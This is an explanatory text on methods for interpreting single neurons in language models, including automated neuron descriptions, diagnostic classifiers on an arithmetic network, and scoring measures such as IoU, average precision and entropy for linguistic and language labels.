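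The 3% figure is poor evidence for that conclusion because BERT never receives such mixtures when it reads text. Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge that the mixtures may be adversarial inputs, which exploit quirks of the network and reveal little about its normal behaviour. A neuron could respond reliably to one particular word in real sentences and still respond far more strongly to a meaningless mixture. The experiment also used single words without context, so it could not detect a neuron that responds to a phrase or a grammatical construction.

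Groups of neurons gave better results. For each of 100 words, Baeumel and colleagues selected the neurons that the word activated most strongly relative to each neuron's maximum, then looked for the input that best activated the whole group. The word closest to this input was never the original word when they used 10 neurons, but it was the original word 67% of the time when they used 250. They take this to mean that BERT encodes a word in roughly 250 to 450 neurons. But they had chosen each group using the word they then recovered, so the result shows only that a few hundred activations are usually enough to identify an input, not that the model stores the word in those neurons.

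### Descriptions written and scored by a language model

OpenAI used GPT-4 instead of people to read the examples and describe every neuron in GPT-2. According to the news site The Decoder, GPT-4 first receives pieces of text with a neuron's activations and writes a description of what the neuron responds to. It then predicts the activations from the description, and a score measures how well the predictions match the real activations. The research group EleutherAI adds that GPT-4 received the text as a list with one token per line, each followed by its activation.

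The score is a correlation. If a is the real activation on a token, s the simulated one, and M_a and M_s are their averages, then

r = Σ(a − M_a)(s − M_s) / √[Σ(a − M_a)² × Σ(s − M_s)²].

The correlation r is 1 if the simulated activations rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real ones and 0 if there is no linear relation. The invented neuron from the beginning had an activation of 2.8 on "dogs", 1.9 on "bus", 0.3 on "children" and an average of 0.1 on the other five words in "Two dogs chase the bus past some children". A simulator using the description "plural nouns" would predict activity on "dogs" and "children" only, which gives r = 0.50. With "words ending in s", it would predict activity on "dogs" and "bus", which gives r = 0.97. The better description scores higher, but only because the text happens to contain "bus" and "children". In a sentence where "dogs" is the only plural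 and the only word ending in s, the two descriptions would score the same.

Most of GPT-4's descriptions scored poorly, and OpenAI found that they were worse than descriptions written by people. Scores improved when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing how the neuron responded to them. They also improved when the model being explained used a different activation function.

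The high scores are less informative than they look. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) explain in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that each score comes from just ten texts, five containing the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. They imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". The score can reveal the mistake only if "2001" appears in one of the five random texts. Otherwise, the description can get a perfect score. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

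Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring descriptions of neurons in vision and language models for this kind of weakness. In one test they randomly removed half of a correct description's labels to make it too narrow, and in another they added labels to make it too broad. A useful score should fall in both cases, but only five of the 18 passed both tests. Correlation passed on an unbiased sample of text but failed on a mixture of top and random examples, the kind of sample OpenAI used. The weakness is therefore more in the choice of text than in the formula. Checking a description only against the inputs that activate the neuron strongly also failed, as the example of the pets would suggest. Oikarinen and colleagues stress that a score that passes may still be unreliable for other reasons.

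### Auditing the best descriptions

OpenAI's dataset covers about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, but only about 1,700 of them, or 0.6%, have a description that scores 0.8 or more. Huang and colleagues audited a random sample of 300 of these high-scoring descriptions. They treated each as the claim that the neuron is active on everything that fits the description and on nothing else.

To test the "everything" part, the researchers needed sentences that fit each description, so they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases and write a sentence around each. To test the "nothing else" part, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron was active and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fit the description. They checked the resulting sentences by hand, found over 95% to be valid and removed the rest.

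On average, the neuron was active on 64% of the cases that fitted its description, and 50% of the cases on which it was active fitted the description. The harmonic mean of these figures is 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons scored 0.00, so GPT-4's descriptions do contain information about their neurons. But even these descriptions, the best 0.6%, were far from identifying all and only the cases on which the neuron was active. The test was strict, because it counted any activation above zero as active, while GPT-4 had written the descriptions to explain strong activations.

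GPT-4 described one neuron as responding to "days of the week", but the neuron was not active on days unless they followed the preposition "on", and it was also consistently active on "Google" and "Facebook" after "on". The description captured the examples' topic but missed the grammatical construction they shared. Another neuron, described as responding to small or minor changes, was about as active on words for big or major ones, so a broader description such as "size of a change" might have been better. Huang and colleagues inspected 100 descriptions that left out words the neuron responded to, and at least six involved opposites. In most cases, the omitted words formed a coherent group with no obvious relation to the description, as one would expect of a polysemantic neuron.

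The researchers also took up to 16 neurons with similar descriptions and trained a probe to predict from their activations whether an input fitted the description. The combined figure rose from 0.60 with one neuron to 0.73 with 16, but with random neurons it rose from 0.29 to 0.69. So with 16 neurons, most of the success comes from the probe, and GPT-4's descriptions add very little.

A description might still identify neurons that the model uses, so Huang and colleagues tested this by changing neurons' activations. In one task, the model completed sentences like "The capital of Canada is" while the researchers replaced some neurons' activations with those from another sentence, such as one about France. If those neurons carry the identity of the country, the answer should change from Ottawa to Paris. Other tasks involved numbers, verb tense and plural agreement. For each task, the researchers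 ranked neurons by how well GPT-4's descriptions of the relevant concept scored, and replaced the activations of increasing percentages of them.

On most tasks, replacing the neurons that GPT-4 chose changed the answer about as often as replacing random neurons. The exception was numbers, where GPT-4's choices did better. Neurons that the researchers chose because their activations correlated with the relevant tokens had much larger effects on all tasks. Comparing GPT-4's choices with these neurons is somewhat unfair, because the correlations came from the test sentences themselves, but the random neurons had no such advantage.

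In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlations, still hundreds of neurons, accounted for 80% of the effect. Huang and colleagues found no task on which replacing a single neuron's activation changed the model's answer in the expected way. Other neurons may make up for the change, as with the neurons for words after "an", but even a high-scoring description is evidently a poor guide to which neurons one would have to change to alter the answer.

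### Splitting up a neuron's behaviour

A single description of a neuron with several unrelated roles will be either incomplete or vague, so *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) produces several. GPT-4o reads the neuron's strongest examples, writes a deliberately broad description and splits it into single conditions. A clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar wording, and the system keeps one from each group. GPT-4o then rewrites each remaining condition up to five times, using a correlation score as feedback. Liu, Miao and colleagues applied the system to the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B.

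The rewriting raised the average score by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer, to between 0.39 and 0.66. Higher scores are not surprising when the highest-scoring description is repeatedly chosen, although Liu and colleagues did use text held out from the original examples. Their main numerical comparison is with the same system without the rewriting step. Their only comparison with an existing method that writes a single description is a set of examples printed side by side.

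The number of roles per neuron, about 5 in Llama and between 2 and 2.5 in the other two models, is harder to interpret. The system clusters pieces of GPT-4o's text, not the examples that activate the neuron, so the number depends on GPT-4o's phrasing. The single-description method described one Llama neuron as responding to American cities such as Corvallis and Stillwater, often in connection with a university. Liu and colleagues' system produced three descriptions for it: the token "Rolla" (a city in Missouri), towns linked to notable institutions, and towns anywhere in the world. These are one idea at three levels of generality, so they are little evidence that the neuron is polysemantic. For another neuron, GPT-4o originally mentioned words like "Calculate" and "Compute", but none of the six final descriptions mentions calculation.

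Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, groups a neuron's strongest examples by how the input activates the neuron. A neuron in a feed-forward block multiplies each number in its input h by a weight in w, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a non-linear function. Foote keeps the separate products, e = (h₁w₁, h₂w₂, …), rather than just their sum. Two examples with products (3, 0) and (0, 3) produce the same activation, but different parts of the input contribute to it, and the cosine similarity between the two sets of products is 0. Clustering examples by these products can therefore separate them without anyone having to describe them first.

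Foote collected up to 100 examples per neuron in GPT-2 Small from 10,000 web texts, accepting any that produced at least 75% of the neuron's maximum activation. One neuron's examples fell into six groups, two of which concerned numbers of events. Another neuron had a common behaviour and a rare one, and examples of the common behaviour outnumbered the others by almost 50 to 1. Someone who read ten of these examples at random would have about an 18% chance of seeing the rare behaviour at all, and could easily dismiss a single odd example.

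Even this method shows only what happens near the top of a neuron's range. The readable examples of Gerstner and Schütze's "again" neuron reached only 45% of its highest activation, so a 75% threshold would have excluded them all.

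## One small network examined by eye and by classifier

An interpretation of a neuron is hard to check when nobody knows what the network should be tracking. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, avoided this problem by training networks on arithmetic instead of English. For each word of an arithmetic expression, they could write down what a given method of calculation would need to store. They then examined the same network by eye and with classifiers.

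### The language and the network

The arithmetic language has 25 words: the whole numbers from −10 to 10, "plus", "minus", and an opening and a closing bracket. Every operation has its own pair of brackets. The meaning of an expression is its value, so ( 10 − ( 5 + 3 ) ) means 2.

The network uses gated recurrent units and has a hidden state of 15 neurons, which Hupkes and colleagues call cells. It reads one word at a time, and after the last word an output layer computes the answer as a weighted sum of the 15 activations. Hupkes and colleagues trained 20 such networks on expressions with one, two, four, five or seven numbers, and tested them on expressions with up to nine. Most of the networks also generalized to lengths absent from training, although their errors grew slowly with length. Hupkes and colleagues analyzed the best of the 20.

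Since the network reads from left to right, it has to store information whenever a bracket opens. Hupkes and colleagues considered two ways to do this. A network using the recursive strategy sets aside the current result and the pending operator when a bracket opens, then starts again from zero. When the bracket closes, it combines the two results.

The cumulative strategy keeps a single running total and adds or subtracts each number as soon as it arrives. A second variable, the mode, is either plus or minus and determines which operation to use. The word "minus" reverses the mode, and "plus" leaves it unchanged. An opening bracket stores the current mode, and the matching closing bracket restores it.

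The example below comes from Hupkes (2020), in *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing*, a doctoral thesis that extends the study. Each column shows the values just after the network has read that word:

| Word | ( | 5 | − | ( | ( | 2 | − | 3 | ) | + | 7 | ) | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive result | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 6 | −1 | −1 |
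| Cumulative result | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Mode | + | + | − | − | − | − | + | + | − | − | − | − | + |

After the 3, the recursive result is −1, the value of the innermost bracket, and the 5 is stored separately. The cumulative result is 6 (5 − 2 + 3), because the 3 comes after two minus signs and is therefore added. The closing bracket then restores the minus mode, so the 7 is subtracted. Both strategies arrive at −1, but they store different intermediate numbers.

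### Reading the 15 cells

Hupkes and colleagues coloured the activations of all 15 cells word by word for three expressions, much as Karpathy and colleagues had done with their quotation cell. They printed the mode next to each word and the output layer's weights below the cells.

Cells 1 and 12 changed sharply whenever the mode switched from plus to minus. Based on the output weights, cell 1 lowered the predicted answer, while cell 12 hardly affected it. Cell 10 looked as if it might track the scope of a minus (the part of the expression it applies to). The last cell seemed to respond to the word "minus" but also to do other things.

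Cell 12 could be important despite its small output weight, because a cell that tracks the mode would not need a large one. The mode is always plus once the last bracket has closed, so at that point it contains no information about the answer. It matters earlier, when it determines how the next number changes the running total. A cell could have that effect through its connections to the other cells, which the output weights do not show.

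The choice of printed expressions also affects what a reader sees. In ( 5 − ( 2 + 3 ) ), a cell for the mode would look the same as a cell for the scope of a minus, since both would switch at the minus and back at the last bracket. In the longer example they differ, because the mode returns to plus for the 3 while the scope of the first minus continues. With only three expressions, a reader can easily mistake one for the other. The reader also had the mode printed alongside, which makes cells that follow the mode easier to notice than cells that follow something nobody has thought of.

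A second plot showed how often each cell's gates were almost fully open or closed. Some cells kept their previous value for a substantial share of the time. This suggests that they serve as memory, but the plot doesn't show what information they store.

Hupkes and colleagues stopped relying on visual inspection for several reasons. Its conclusions covered only small parts of what the network does, and they were impressions, since nobody can inspect the cells over thousands of expressions. Reading cells one at a time also misses information spread over several cells and makes it hard to interpret a cell that does several things at once. These problems all get worse as networks grow.

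Hupkes and colleagues also trained an even smaller network, with only two neurons. Its structure followed the brackets of each expression, which forced it to calculate recursively. They plotted its two activations as points on a plane. After an addition, one neuron was close to 1 and the other varied between expressions; after a subtraction, the reverse was true. Neither neuron had a fixed role, but they could explain how the pair worked from the plot. Visual inspection can therefore handle information that neurons carry jointly, if there are few enough neurons to plot together.

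### Testing the whole state

For the 15-cell network, Hupkes and colleagues used what they call diagnostic classifiers. *Analyzing and Interpreting* (2019), a review of work presented at a workshop, lists "probing" and "decoding" as other names for the same technique. Here the labels were not linguistic categories but the values that some quantity should have after each word. For a number, such as a running total, the prediction from the activations h₁ to h₁₅ is

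w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₁₅h₁₅ + b,

where training chooses the weights w and the constant b. There were three targets: the recursive result, the cumulative result and the mode.

The classifiers were linear, as in this formula, because a more powerful one might calculate the running total itself instead of finding it in the network. The network's own output layer is also linear, so information used for the answer is probably available in this form. Success after the last word is weak evidence, because by then both strategies have reached the answer and training has made it available to a linear layer, so the classifiers need to be tested on the earlier words.

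The classifier predicted the mode with an accuracy of 0.98 to 1.0 on expressions with up to five numbers, and 0.93 on expressions with nine. The mode is plus more often than minus, so these figures should be compared with the accuracy of always answering "plus". If the two operators are equally common, that answer is right after 80% of the words in two-number expressions and 55% to 76% of the words in nine-number expressions, depending on how the brackets are arranged. An accuracy of 0.93 on the longest expressions is therefore better evidence than a perfect score on the shortest.

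Hupkes and colleagues compared the predicted values of the two running results with the correct ones over 5,000 nine-number expressions. The correlation was 0.95 for the cumulative result and 0.52 for the recursive result. The network therefore seems to store something close to a running total and probably does not store subtotals separately. The second conclusion is less certain, because a linear classifier could miss subtotals stored in a more complicated form.

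In an expression whose brackets all open at the beginning, such as ( ( 3 − 1 ) − 4 ), the two strategies have the same result after every word. Many longer expressions contain stretches like this. A network that followed only the cumulative strategy would therefore still produce some correlation with the recursive result, so the 0.52 does not mean that this network partly follows the recursive strategy.

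The match with the cumulative strategy was not exact. The correct total often stays the same for several words, but the predicted total changed a little after every word, as if the network processed each number gradually. *Diagnostic Classifiers*, a 2016 workshop version of the study by Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema, also reported relatively high errors for the running total on expressions consisting of a single number. These errors are surprising for a network that keeps a running total, because the total in such expressions is just the number itself.

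### Where the strategy failed

The biggest mismatch concerned the arrangement of the brackets. The classifiers for the cumulative strategy did very well on fully left-branching expressions, such as ( ( ( 3 − 1 ) − 4 ) − 2 ), and poorly on fully right-branching ones, such as ( 3 − ( 1 − ( 4 − 2 ) ) ). The network's own answers were also much worse on right-branching expressions, so the classifiers may have done poorly there partly because the network's state did not contain the correct total.

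Veldhoen and colleagues thought this fitted the cumulative strategy, because right-branching expressions should require more memory. In the longer paper, Hupkes and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, and they seem to be right. A stored mode matters only if another number follows the closing bracket. In a right-branching expression, all the brackets close after the last number, so the stored modes are never needed. In a left-branching expression, they are needed after almost every closing bracket.

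The excellent results on left-branching expressions also cannot show which strategy the network uses, because both strategies give identical results there. They are less impressive too because the mode is easy to determine, since it depends only on whether a minus has appeared since the last other operator or closing bracket. In a right-branching expression, the mode depends on whether the number of minus signs so far is odd or even, at least until the brackets begin to close. The evidence for the cumulative strategy therefore comes mainly from expressions that mix the two arrangements.

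In the thesis, Hupkes suggests that the network uses a shortcut, storing a mode only when a bracket opens after a minus. In a left-branching expression, every bracket opens before the first minus, so the network stores nothing. In a right-branching expression, brackets that open after a minus accumulate, and the network stores modes it will never need because the input so far doesn't show that they are unnecessary.

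Hupkes tested this idea by training classifiers to predict whether the current word is inside the scope of at least one minus, and how many brackets still have to close before that scope ends. The classifiers predicted both easily in nearly all the networks. This supports the idea that the networks use the shortcut, although knowing the scope of a minus might be useful for other strategies too. A more direct test would be to give the networks right-branching expressions without minus signs. If Hupkes is right, these should be about as easy as left-branching ones.

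### What the classifiers say about single cells

The classifiers showed that the network's state as a whole contains the mode and a good approximation of the running total, which the coloured activations could not establish. A reader of the heatmap would probably have missed the running total, because no cell looked like a candidate for it. But the classifiers don't confirm the roles suspected for cells 1 and 12. A classifier that uses all 15 cells could reach the same accuracy on the mode whether cell 1 carried it alone, cell 12 did, or every cell carried a small part.

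A classifier's weights can be misleading about how many cells carry a piece of information, as an example in Hupkes's thesis shows. The classifier for the scope of a minus gave high weights to several cells, which suggested that the information was spread among them. Hupkes then set all the weights but one to zero, repeated this for each cell, and found that a single cell could predict the scope almost perfectly. The same was true of the best LSTM trained on the task.

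This test is better at finding such a cell than at ruling one out. Training chose the weights and the constant b for all the cells together, so a cell that would do well with its own classifier may do badly with the original constant. The result also doesn't show that the other cells lacked the information. Hupkes mentions that the extra weights might reflect traces of the network's earlier attempts to solve the task, or some protection against errors.

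The scope of a minus is also the role that Hupkes and colleagues had tentatively suggested for cell 10. Hupkes does not connect the two findings, so this doesn't confirm the guess about cell 10, but it does show that the guess was sensible, because some cell has that role. The finding also complicates the argument for using classifiers. Visual inspection can miss information that several cells share, but a classifier that uses every cell can make information look shared when one cell is enough.

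Like any probe, the classifiers could test only for quantities someone had thought of. If the network had used a third strategy, the classifiers might have predicted both results poorly, and researchers would have learned little from the scores about what to try next.

### From arithmetic to English

Hupkes and colleagues chose arithmetic because it has nested structure like that of English but no ambiguity, irregular forms or idioms. The meaning of an expression is a single number, and each strategy determines an exact value after every word. In English, annotators can mark whether the subject of a sentence is plural, but there is no agreed value for what a sentence means halfway through.

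This network also had 15 cells and learned from correct answers, whereas a language model has thousands of neurons and learns by predicting words. The fact that it keeps a running total is therefore no reason to expect a language model to process nested clauses in a similar way. Hupkes and colleagues argue only that the classifiers should remain usable in networks too large to inspect cell by cell, and they had not yet tested this.

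*Under the Hood* (2018) used classifiers to study how an English language model tracks agreement between subjects and verbs, which supports the claim that the method carries over to natural language. But a successful result is harder to interpret in English than in arithmetic, where researchers can generate as many expressions as they need to separate two explanations. Hupkes points out that a model may rely on rules of thumb that ignore sentence structure, and that it is difficult to exclude them all in natural text. For instance, a classifier that predicts a plural subject might be relying on the nearest noun.

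Researchers also have to establish separately, for each network and each property, whether one neuron or many carry the information. In an English language model that Hupkes studied, two units carried most of the information about whether a distant subject was singular or plural, while information about nearby subjects was spread across more units.

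## Scoring single neurons against labelled text

The most direct way to check whether a neuron encodes a linguistic label is to compare that neuron's activations alone with the labels. Researchers use several scores for this, and the same neuron can score very well on one and poorly on another.

### One neuron, several scores

Suppose annotators have labelled 1,000 words, of which 200 are nouns. A neuron is active on 50 of the words, and 45 of those are nouns.

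| Score | What it divides | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Active nouns by all active words | 45/50 = 0.90 |
| Recall | Active nouns by all nouns | 45/200 = 0.225 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | Active nouns by all words that are active, nouns or both | 45/205 = 0.22 |

Someone who reads this neuron's top examples will find that about nine in ten words are nouns and call it a noun neuron, which in effect estimates its precision. But the neuron is inactive on 155 of the 200 nouns, and only the other two scores show this. Accuracy would also hide the problem, because the neuron's 0.84 looks high even though always answering "not a noun" would score 0.80.

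Papers differ in which measure they call precision and which they call recall. Oikarinen and colleagues swap the two names used in the table, because they ask how well the label predicts the neuron's activity rather than how well the activity predicts the label. IoU is the same in both directions.

### Searching for the best label

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, used intersection over union (IoU) to search for a label for each neuron instead of testing a proposed one. They also let labels combine through AND, OR and NOT, in case no single label fitted. Their search scores each label on its own and keeps the ten best. It then repeatedly extends each of these with one more label and keeps the ten best results, up to a maximum length.

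Mu and Andreas studied a language model that takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. They examined the 1,024 neurons of its last hidden layer on 10,000 sentence pairs. The labels recorded which part-of-speech tags and which of 2,000 common words appeared in each sentence, and how many words the two sentences shared.

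Many neurons followed simple rules about words. The formula for neuron 15 was roughly "the hypothesis contains *eating*, *sitting* or *sleeping*", with an IoU of 0.239. Neuron 870 tended to be active when "man" appeared in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and its formula scored 0.123. Neuron 473 scored 0.586, yet Mu and Andreas describe its role as unclear. Its formula amounts to "the premise contains a noun", with a few exceptions. Nearly every premise contains a noun, and when a label applies to almost every input, the IoU is close to the share of inputs on which the neuron is active. A neuron that was active at random on 60% of the pairs would score about 0.6. An IoU is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the same label would score by chance.

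Longer formulas also score higher. In an image model that Mu and Andreas studied, the average best IoU rose from 0.059 with single labels to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten labels. Some rise is inevitable, because the search can always keep the shorter formula, and a formula chosen and scored on the same examples will partly fit chance features of those examples. But some longer formulas correct a misleading label. The best single label for one image neuron was "bullring", only because the list of labels contained nothing like "sports field". The longer formula listed pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields.

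The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) objects that Mu and Andreas never validated their formulas against the model. That is a little harsh, since they used the formulas to write sentences that changed the model's answers in predictable ways.

### Scores that use no threshold

IoU treats a neuron as either active or inactive. Average precision uses the order of its activations instead. Suau and colleagues (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, reduce each unit's response to a sentence to one number, rank all the sentences by it, and check whether those that express a given concept come first. If P sentences express the concept, then

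AP = (1/P) × the sum of the precision at rank k, over every rank k that holds one of the P sentences.

With five sentences and the concept at ranks 1, 2 and 4, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4)/3 = 0.92. For the noun neuron, suppose the 45 active nouns rank first, the five other active words next, and the remaining 950 words follow in random order. Its average precision is then about 0.44, against about 0.20 for a random ranking. The measure gives full credit for the nouns that activate the neuron and much less for the other nouns.

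Suau and colleagues call the units with the highest scores for a concept its expert units. A large model has so many units that a few will score well on any set of sentences by chance, especially a small set. *ExpertLens* (2025) reports that expert neurons are stable across datasets and models, which they would not be if their scores were due to chance.

The score remains in use. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) applies it to neurons inside feed-forward blocks, using each neuron's value only at the last token of the sentence. If a neuron responds strongly to a word in the middle but is inactive by the last token, the earlier response does not count toward its score.

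The mean-difference score is simpler still:

mean activation where the label applies − mean activation where it does not.

The invented neuron in "Two dogs chase the bus past some children" has a mean difference of 1.55 − 0.4 = 1.15 for plural nouns. A neuron that drops from 2.0 to zero on plurals scores −2.0. This large negative score shows that the neuron distinguishes plurals, even though its precision and recall for them are both zero. Antverg and Belinkov used mean differences to rank neurons in their comparison of methods.

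The mean difference poorly detects labels that are too narrow. For example, a neuron with an activation of 1 on exactly the ten words in 1,000 that carry a label, and 0 elsewhere, has a mean difference of 1 and an IoU of 1. If five of the ten words lose the label, the IoU falls to 0.5, but the mean difference falls only to 0.995, because those five words are averaged with 990 others whose activation is 0. This is why the mean difference failed the tests that Oikarinen and colleagues ran with missing and extra labels. IoU passed both, and so did the area under the precision–recall curve, which average precision approximates.

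### How the threshold favours some labels

Precision, recall and IoU all depend on the threshold above which a neuron counts as active. In the language model, Mu and Andreas set this threshold at zero, a natural choice because the network turns every negative value into zero. In the image model, they set each neuron's threshold so that only 0.5% of its activations exceeded it.

That second rule would leave five of the 1,000 words active. Even if all five were nouns, the IoU for "noun" could not exceed 5/200, or 0.025, while a label that fitted only those five words would score 1. A high threshold therefore favours narrow labels, whatever the neuron does.

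La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, saw this kind of effect in image models. When they lowered the threshold, some categories of label scored highest more often and others less often. They argue that the highest activations give only a partial view of a neuron, so they cluster its non-zero activations into several ranges and search for the best formula for each range. Gerstner and Schütze's "again" neuron had the same problem in a language model.

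### Words that pass for grammar

A neuron can score well on a grammatical label because it responds to one common word. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that detect particular tokens in OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They examined neurons inside the feed-forward blocks, which in these models are either at zero or active. To count as a token detector, a neuron had to meet two conditions over more than five million tokens of text:

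- It was active at least 95% of the time that any of its tokens (five at most) occurred.
- Those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activity.

The largest model had 5,351 such neurons. Most detected variants of a single word, such as its capitalized and lowercase forms.

A neuron that detects only "children" has a precision of 1 for plural nouns, so anyone who checks only its active words could mistake it for a plural neuron. Its very low recall would reveal the mistake. Recall is less helpful for categories that consist of a few very common words. If "the" made up 60% of the determiners in a corpus, a neuron that detected only "the" would have a precision of 1 and an IoU of 0.60 for "determiner", far above the noun neuron's 0.22. Scoring the neuron on determiners other than "the" would show that it doesn't detect the whole category.

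Homographs, words with more than one meaning or category, provide another check because the word stays the same while the label changes. Suau and colleagues included them among their concepts and found few expert units for them in the first blocks of the network. This fits Voita and colleagues' description of token detectors as a feature of the early layers.

Voita and colleagues also found neurons whose activity depended mostly on a token's position in the text. Some were active only within certain ranges of positions, whatever the words. If a researcher feeds the model one sentence at a time, position in the text is also position in the sentence, so a neuron that responds to early positions could look like one that responds to subjects.

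The next word can make a neuron's score misleading in the same way. Arora and colleagues describe a neuron in the part of Llama 3.1 8B that chooses between singular and plural verbs. The neuron is active before forms of "be" in several languages. Such a neuron could score quite well for "a verb comes next" while having little to do with verbs in general. Another neuron in the same circuit is active on plural nouns across languages, which is harder to explain by one word or a final s. However, Arora and colleagues named both neurons from their top examples and did not score them.

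### Thirty thousand tests

Researchers often attach a p-value to a score, which is the probability of a result at least as strong if the neuron and the label were unrelated. This works for one neuron and one label chosen in advance. But testing a layer of 768 neurons against 40 tags takes 30,720 tests, and about 307 of them will fall below p = 0.01 even if no neuron is related to any tag. A long table that reports only the best results can therefore consist entirely of chance matches.

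One remedy is to divide the limit by the number of tests, which here means accepting only p-values below about 0.0000003. Another is to repeat the test on new text, where only about three of the 307 accidental results should pass again at the same limit. Neither remedy prevents confusion between words and grammar. A detector for "the" will pass as a determiner neuron in every new corpus, and its p-value will shrink as the corpus grows.

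### Part-of-speech neurons in Llama 3

Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, combined scoring, significance tests and a check on new data. They looked for neurons in Llama-3-8B involved in predicting a noun, verb, adjective or adverb as the next word. They searched the feed-forward blocks, which have 14,336 neurons in each of the 32 layers.

The text consisted of 4,800 unfinished sentences from the British National Corpus. Saki Norouzi and colleagues kept a sentence only if the real next word and ten continuations by GPT-4o-mini all had the same part of speech. They used half the sentences to find neurons and the other half to check those neurons.

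For each sentence, the researchers gave every neuron an attribution score, which estimates how much the neuron contributed to the model's prediction. They computed the score by raising the neuron's value from zero to its actual level in ten steps and adding up the effects. They called the 5% of neurons with the highest scores in each layer "active", so the term does not refer to high activation. For each part of speech and layer, they selected the 100 neurons that were most often in this top 5%, which gave 6,623 different neurons in all.

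A neuron that often contributes may do so for every part of speech equally. To remove such neurons, Saki Norouzi and colleagues compared each neuron's four counts O with the counts E expected from the mix of sentences:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E.

If a neuron is in the top 5% for 240 sentences, we would expect 100 of them to come before nouns by chance, 100 before verbs, 25 before adjectives and 15 before adverbs. Counts of 140, 60, 25 and 15 would give χ² = 32, far above the 7.8 needed for p < 0.05. Of the 6,623 neurons, 5,228 passed this test.

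About 331 would pass by chance alone, so multiple testing cannot explain most of the result. But Saki Norouzi and colleagues do not describe correcting for it, and 331 is probably too low because they had already picked each neuron for occurring frequently with some part of speech in the same sentences. That selection makes uneven counts more likely.

They trained one classifier per layer on the second half of the data to predict the next word's part of speech. Each classifier's input was a list of ones and zeros recording which of the selected neurons were in the top 5% for that sentence. Accuracy averaged 0.84 across the layers, rising from 0.73 in the first five to 0.92 in the last five. The last layer's classifier reached 0.91 with only 97 neurons. Always answering "noun" would give an accuracy of about 0.42.

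These figures are less informative about the neurons than they look. An attribution score depends on the output it is calculated for, so a pattern of scores can contain information about the predicted word that the activations alone do not. The classifiers therefore don't show that the part of speech can be predicted from the activations alone. It is also unclear how much the χ² test contributed, because the results table gives the same accuracies with and without it in nearly every layer, even where it removed half the neurons.

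The study did not control for the identity of the next word. If many of the verbs were forms of "be" and "have", neurons tied to those few words would help the classifier as much as neurons for verbs in general. The previous word poses a similar problem, because the study chose sentences that allow only one part of speech next, and these will often end in a word like "to" that indicates which one. A neuron that detects "to" would then look like a verb neuron. Training the classifier on some words and testing it on others would have separated these possibilities.

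Switching off the 5,228 neurons changed the part of speech of the model's next word in 41.2% of cases on average, compared with 3.6% for an equal number of random neurons. The difference is large, but the 5,228 neurons were selected because they contribute heavily to predictions, and most random neurons do not. A fairer comparison would have used the 1,395 neurons that contributed just as regularly but failed the χ² test.

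### Scores for whole languages

Researchers also score neurons for the language of a text, a label that costs almost nothing to produce. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, used a score that Tang and colleagues had introduced a year earlier. For each language k, one finds the share of tokens on which a neuron is active and divides it by the sum of these shares over all languages, which gives r_k. The score is the entropy

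−Σ r_k log r_k.

The entropy is zero if the neuron is active in only one language. With seven languages, it reaches its maximum of 1.95 if the neuron is equally active in all of them. A neuron active on 30% of French tokens and 1% of the tokens in each of the six other languages has an entropy of 0.75.

Gurgurov and colleagues first kept only neurons that were unusually active in at least one language, because a neuron active only on a single French word would also get a perfect zero. Among the 1% of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B with the lowest scores, they found 681 for Chinese and 1,492 for Tibetan. Swedish and Danish shared 290 neurons, about three quarters of each language's total. This fits the fact that the two languages are related, but they also share a lot of spelling, which Gurgurov and colleagues mention as a possible factor. Similarly, a neuron counted as Tibetan may be responding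 to the script rather than the language.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) objects to the entropy score because it uses only the share of activations above zero. Suppose a neuron's activation is always between 1 and 2 in English and between 3 and 4 in every other language. The neuron is active on all tokens in all languages, so it gets the worst possible entropy, although its value always distinguishes English from the others. The score also does not reflect differences between languages that lie entirely below zero.

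The proposed alternative compares the whole distribution of activations. If p(v) and q(v) are the densities of a neuron's activation v in two languages, their overlap is

∫ min(p(v), q(v)) dv,

which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that never meet. The method splits the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between them is as small as possible, and keeps the neurons with the cleanest splits.

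One test in Llama 3.1 8B replaced the activations of the chosen neurons with their average in other languages. Per neuron, this harmed predictions in the intended language 4.9 times as much for neurons chosen by the new method as for neurons chosen by entropy. The new method had chosen fewer neurons, which could inflate the per-neuron figure. But with equal numbers of neurons, replacing the activations of those it chose still did more damage to the intended language relative to the damage to other languages. Most of the neurons it found for English had a negative average activation on English text, so a score based on positive activations could not have found them.

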